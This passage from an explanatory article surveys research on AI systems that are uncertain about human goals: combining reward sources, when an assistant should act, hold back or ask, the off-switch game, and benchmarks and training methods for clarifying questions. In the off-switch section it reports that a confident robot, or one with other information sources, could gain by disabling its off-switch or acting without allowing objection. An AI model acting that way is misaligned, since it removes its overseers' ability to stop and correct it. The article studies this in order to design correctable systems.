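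Multiplying the likelihoods can then favour an option that is neither source's top option. Suppose her words make toast 1,000 times as likely as cake, her behaviour makes cake 1,000 times as likely as toast, and each source makes pasta a tenth as likely as its top option. Toast and cake each get 1 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000, while pasta gets 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100. If all three meals were equally likely at first, the system becomes 83% sure that she wants pasta. This would be correct if the system had modelled both sources accurately, but their conflict suggests that it hasn't.

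*Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD) instead falls back on a broader distribution over goals. It starts with one reward function from each of two sources and simulates the behaviour that each would produce. It then mixes the two sets of behaviour in a random proportion and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that explains the mixture. Repeating this with other proportions gives a range of reward functions between the two sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any of these is at least as good for the person, on average, as following the worse of the two originals, though this guarantees little if both originals are bad.

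The researchers compared seven ways of combining rewards in a simulated kitchen. The agent could turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it couldn't reverse any step. It tried to avoid steps that would rule out goals that were still possible. One reward source gave 3 points for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. With MIRD, the agent made dough, which it could use for cake or toast but not for pasta.

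The MIRD-IF variant takes the weight for each food from either source independently. It can therefore combine one source's 0 for toast with the other's 0 for cake, which leaves pasta as the only food worth making. The agent kept the flour when it used this variant. That makes no progress if Alice wants cake or toast, whereas MIRD does. But if both sources are partly wrong and she wants pasta, MIRD has used up the flour she needed.

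Both versions of MIRD were better than the alternatives at stopping a source with a much larger reward from overriding the weaker one, though they sometimes left the agent doing nothing. MIRD may also be too slow for realistic problems, because it has to run inverse reinforcement learning separately for every reward function it samples.

A distribution can also be so broad that it fails to reflect what the sources agree on. In another test, both sources favoured cake, and six of the seven methods led the agent to bake one. The seventh put a bell curve around the average of the two reward functions. This left about a one-in-five chance that Alice disliked cake, so the agent didn't bake one.

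## When should a system act, hold back or ask?

When the email assistant reaches the unpaid invoice, it has to delete the message, leave it alone or ask the user, even if the feedback so far leaves its posterior evenly split. The best choice depends on how likely the user is to want the message kept and on how much each mistake would harm her.

Suppose a wrong deletion costs 20 points, leaving a message she wanted gone costs 5, and a question costs 2 because it interrupts her. Assume for now that her answers are always right. If p is the probability that she wants the message kept, the expected costs are

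delete: 20p

leave alone: 5(1 − p)

ask: 2

The assistant should delete the message when p is below 0.1, leave it alone when p is above 0.6, and ask when p is in between, because these choices lose the fewest points on average. If it couldn't ask, it would switch from deleting to leaving at p = 0.2, where either choice loses 4 points on average.

If the two email rules are equally likely, p is 0.5 for the invoice, so the assistant asks. If the one-month rule is 19 times as likely as the other, p is 0.05 and the assistant deletes the invoice without asking. A robot that planned for the worst case, as in Lavaland, would compare the worst-case losses of 20, 5 and 2 and ask about every message, however sure it was.

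### What moves the limits

The table shows how the limits change with the cost of a wrong deletion and the reliability of the user's answers.

| Cost of a wrong deletion | Her answers are right | Delete if p is below | Leave alone if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Always | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 4, because she can restore the message | Always | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 200, because the deletion is permanent | Always | 0.01 | 0.60 |
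| 20 | 95% of the time | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 80% of the time | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 95% of the time | 0.01 | 0.19 |

If her answers are always right, making deletion permanent changes only the lower limit, so the assistant has to be much surer before it deletes. The choice between asking and leaving the message alone still depends only on how much a question would bother her and how much clutter would.

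Less reliable answers narrow the range from both sides. At 80% accuracy, asking is worthwhile only when p is between 0.18 and 0.25, and at 75%, never. When deletion is permanent and she answers wrongly 5% of the time, the upper limit falls from 0.60 to 0.19. She might approve a disastrous deletion by mistake, and the assistant can avoid that risk only by leaving the message alone.

A question is more useful if its answer also applies to later messages. If one reliable answer settled ten equally doubtful messages, the penalty for asking would be 0.2 points per message, and the assistant should ask whenever p is between 0.01 and 0.96. This favours asking about a disputed rule before handling most of the messages it covers.

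### The off-switch game

A person can also influence a system by stopping it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that wants what is best for a person would let her switch it off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to her, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot doesn't know U.

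A rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive. By waiting, the robot keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Compared with the better of its other two options, it gains

gain = the smaller of E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)

The first term is what the robot would lose by switching itself off when the action was good, and the second is what it would lose by acting when the action was bad. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both cases.

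Compared with leaving a message alone, deleting it is worth +5 if the user wants it gone and −20 if she wants it kept. If p is the probability that she wants it kept, the gain from waiting for her decision is the smaller of 5(1 − p) and 20p. This gain peaks at 4 points when p is 0.2 and is exactly 2 when p is 0.1 or 0.6. Those were also the limits for asking a question with a 2-point penalty, because the off-switch game is the same decision with no penalty for asking.

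The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, from 1 point at p = 0.05 to 0.2 points at p = 0.01. If the user makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, these gains become 0.71 and −0.06. The robot that is 99% sure would do slightly better, by its own estimate, if it deleted the message without giving her the chance to object. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt should wait only for a person who never errs.

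They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, which measures how strongly her decision depends on the action's value. She makes a correction when she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the person judges actions. The second is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. Suppose a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, and the toddler presses a stop button at random 30% of the time. The slope is 0, so if the trip is worth 10 points on average, offering the button loses 3 points.

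A developer could make a robot more likely to wait by overstating its uncertainty, but this would make the robot less useful. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its stated uncertainty matched the evidence. Overstating uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The robot's own confidence determines the gain, so the game offers little protection against a robot that is confidently wrong. An ensemble whose members all learned the one-month rule would put p near 0 for the invoice. The game also has only one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might gain by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself.

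### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

A system that doesn't represent several goals could still ask for help when something looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). Their agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then played 1,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. At any step it could ask for help, and a second agent, trained on the new kind of level, would choose its action.

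In the first tests, the agent asked when it was unsure which action to take. The researchers tried five measures of this uncertainty, and all helped the agent reach the coin more often, even when it asked rarely. But it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. It hardly ever asked when it mattered, on meeting the coin in the middle of a level, because "move right" still gave it a clear answer there and its uncertainty was low.

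Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a program that measures how much a scene differs from those in training. This worked better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal representation of the scene. Yet asking at random times did about as well as the detector, and significantly better than asking when unsure. Random requests probably helped because many came early in a level, before the agent made its mistake.

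The researchers trained separate programs on the new levels to decide when to hand over control, and these far outperformed every other method. One that received the screen image handed over control 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another, which received only the original agent's internal representation, did so near ledges, regardless of where the coin was. The original agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, so no measure of its internal uncertainty could reveal that the coin had moved.

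A later paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), studies the same problem without letting the agent train on the new situations. It introduces a set of test environments in which the agent must learn when to hand over control to an expert it has no contact with during training.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves what asking can achieve when some mistakes are permanent. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward. An agent that learns by trial and error cannot find out which is which without risking permanently low reward, but a mentor can show it the right action.

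Their agent asks the mentor when its situation is too far from those it already knows, and otherwise relies on what the mentor did in similar situations. Under standard assumptions, its average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. Halving the bound on average regret takes roughly 16 times as many steps when one feature describes each situation, and about four million times as many when ten features do.

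*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) shows that, in general, an agent must keep asking at a steady rate or it will almost surely cause a catastrophe. It can ask less and less often only if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. The agent also needs a measure of similarity that reflects what matters. Otherwise it will have no reason to ask, like the robot that can't tell lava from dirt.

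### What missing information costs language-model agents

Language models are trained on text about coins and invoices, so they might detect gaps that the CoinRun agent could not. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this by deleting one or two pieces of information from complete instructions. Each piece concerned the goal, a constraint, an input such as a file, or the context. The researchers made 285 incomplete tasks from three existing benchmarks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. The simulated user had the full instructions but revealed only the deleted information.

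The table shows results on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require software tools. A model succeeded at a task if at least one of three attempts worked.

| Model | Complete instructions | Information missing | Missing, but able to ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
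| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The size of the drop partly reflects the choice of tasks. A task qualified only if the first three models solved its complete version, and in half of the incomplete tasks, agents had always failed without the missing information. Even so, most of the models recovered more than half of their losses by asking. The gains were smaller on simulated office work, at 4 to 7 percentage points. On code repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

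Asking more often didn't always make good use of the user's time. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions on MCP-Atlas and gained the least from each one. A language model that reviewed the conversations found needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts in which it asked questions. Gemini 3 Flash more often asked too little.

The agents did respond to how disruptive a question would be. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions over 300 attempts with the waiting user and 124 with the executive. The average share of each task completed rose by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and by 16.7 with the executive. The extra 142 questions therefore added 8.9 points, about half as much per question as the first 124. This is roughly what we would expect from an agent that weighs the value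 of each question against the disruption, since it should drop the less valuable questions first when interruptions become more disruptive.

When the researchers replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. Deleting the detail completely sometimes made the gap more obvious. "Tidy up my old mail" is vague in the same way, because it sounds like a complete instruction but both email rules fit it.

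### When a late answer still helps

In the email example, an answer is equally useful at any time before the deletion. But in longer tasks, later steps build on earlier assumptions. An agent might base 30 steps of a report on calendar quarters before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly answers lose their value. For 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW*, the study supplied the missing information at a fixed point, whether or not the agent had noticed the gap. The table shows the success rate on MCP-Atlas, averaged over four models.

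| Information arrives | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through a task. Information about inputs lost value more gradually, perhaps because agents can find some files by searching.

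The paper's abstract includes the stronger claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. The detailed results only partly support this. The clearest case is an input supplied 90% of the way through, where the difference amounts to about two of 28 combinations of model and task. Late answers still helped on code repairs, where agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it.

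Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask questions, running each through 100 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session and Claude halfway through, which is late for questions about the goal. Claude asked less often than GPT-5.2 but succeeded in 11% of sessions, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2. Claude's questions may have been better chosen, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

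A model's ask rate can vary widely between tests. In *LHAW*, the same three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of attempts at office tasks from the same benchmark. The selection of tasks and details of the set-up differed, but the gap is large enough that a single ask rate is a poor guide to how a model will behave elsewhere.

### The software around the model

A *harness* is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the harness matters by running five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). Each of the 48 tasks had one complete version and six with ambiguous or missing information, for 20,160 runs in all.

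Agents running in NullClaw asked for clarification in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other harnesses. Average ask rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, although NullClaw accounts for most of that difference. No single harness was best for every model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Developers who test how often a model asks for clarification in one harness therefore can't assume that the result will hold in another.

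Nobody answered the agents' questions in these tests. To estimate the benefit of an answer, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and substituted the same system's results on the complete task. These estimates, shown in the last column of the table, assume that the user would supply everything missing and that the agent would use it perfectly.

| Version of the task | Finished the work | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if the user had answered |
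|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent that doesn't know the goal usually gets stuck, which is a sign that it should ask, but a missing constraint gives no such sign. When researchers removed a constraint from the instructions, agents finished the work as often as they did with complete instructions, but they nearly always violated the constraint. Their score of 0% is harsh, since some of them had no way to know the constraint. When the researchers made the constraint ambiguous instead, agents finished the work and obeyed the constraint 33.7% of the time.

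The email user's exception for unpaid invoices is a constraint of this kind. An assistant that doesn't know about it can clear the whole inbox without anything stopping it. It will ask only if it first considers which messages a reasonable person might want to keep.

### Training a model to ask

Most models learn from examples in which a good response is an answer. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that fine-tuning a model on example conversations improved its answers, but the model still never asked a question. Their method, CIGAsk, adds one reward for asking useful questions and another for asking at the right time.

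Suppose someone asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table in front of the model lists figures for 2018 and 2019. A useful question would ask which year the person means. CIGAsk scores a question by its *counterfactual information gain*:

gain = ln P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

A frozen copy of the model supplies both probabilities. If the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is ln 2, or about 0.69. "Could you provide more context?" produces little gain, because the person will probably repeat the request. Freezing the copy keeps the scoring standard constant during training. In tests where the model being trained scored its own questions, its answers were much worse.

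The second reward uses labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear. The model gets +0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request, −0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one, and 0 if it answers a clear one directly.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, with GPT-4o simulating the user, and tested it on 1,952 questions about financial tables. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how closely the wording matched the correct answer.

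| Training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk without the timing reward | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk without information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Most requests are clear, so asking about 26% of the clear ones produces more needless questions than useful ones. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so 1,000 requests would lead to about 140 useful questions and 218 needless ones. In the email user's inbox, where the rules disagree on only 2% of messages, the same rates of asking would produce 17 useful questions and 255 needless ones, and she would soon stop reading them. On two sets of general-knowledge questions the model had not trained on, it asked in only 5.6% and 9.4% of cases.

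The timing reward also does not depend on what is at stake. Asking instead of answering raises the reward by 0.6 if the request is ambiguous and lowers it by 0.3 if the request is clear. On its own, the reward therefore favours asking whenever the chance of ambiguity is above one in three, whether a mistake would misfile a receipt or delete the only copy of a contract.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model on how a question affects the final result. A reply can be informative without improving the result much, as with the question about filing receipts. CIGAsk gives little credit for information that has no bearing on the correct answer, but it doesn't measure whether the model being trained can use a reply to make a better decision.

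CLEAT estimates the value of a question by running the rest of the task several times from the same point, with the same simulated user. In some runs the agent first asks the question, and in others it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking something later. The difference in average results is the value of the question *to that agent*. If the agent ignores the reply, the value is zero, however informative the reply was. A small separate model, the controller, learns to predict these values. In use, it picks the candidate question with the highest predicted value and asks it if that value is above zero.

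The value of a question changes as the agent learns, so the controller has to keep learning too. When the researchers stopped updating it early in training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points across six tests. Choosing which questions to try in training by estimated information gain gave worse results than using predicted value in all six tests, and worse results than no guidance at all in two of them. With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten of its test settings. It scored 63.7% on travel planning, against 50.5% for the best alternative, and correctly judged whether an instruction was incomplete 84.0% of the time, against 77.5%.

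CIGAsk and CLEAT have not been tested on the same tasks with the same model, so these figures don't show which is better. CIGAsk needs correct answers and labels for ambiguity, while CLEAT needs a simulated user and a task that it can restart from the middle, which is hard to arrange with a real person.

CLEAT could also ask too many questions. It subtracts a penalty for asking only if the benchmark specifies one. With no penalty and perfectly reliable answers, the email assistant should ask about every message it isn't certain about, so a developer would have to add a realistic penalty for taking up the user's time. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) penalises needless questions more directly. Its score combines the share of gaps an agent resolves with the share of its questions that address a real gap. Training on a reward based on this score improved a 32-billion-parameter model's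 judgement about when to ask.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also give models written guidance on unclear instructions. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). In the email example, an assistant following this guidance would focus on the messages on which the two rules disagree.

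OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents with incomplete instructions should fill in details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. Sometimes this is better than asking or leaving things alone. Suppose the email assistant can move a doubtful message to an archive, and loses 1 point for doing so whether or not the user wanted to keep the message. Archiving then loses fewer points than asking, and is the best choice whenever p is between 0.05 and 0.8.

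But the assistant doesn't learn what to do with the next invoice just by archiving this one. If the user restores the invoice, the assistant learns that she wanted it, but if she doesn't, her silence is only weak evidence that she didn't want it. An assistant that expects many more invoices may therefore do better to ask, even though it loses 2 points by asking.
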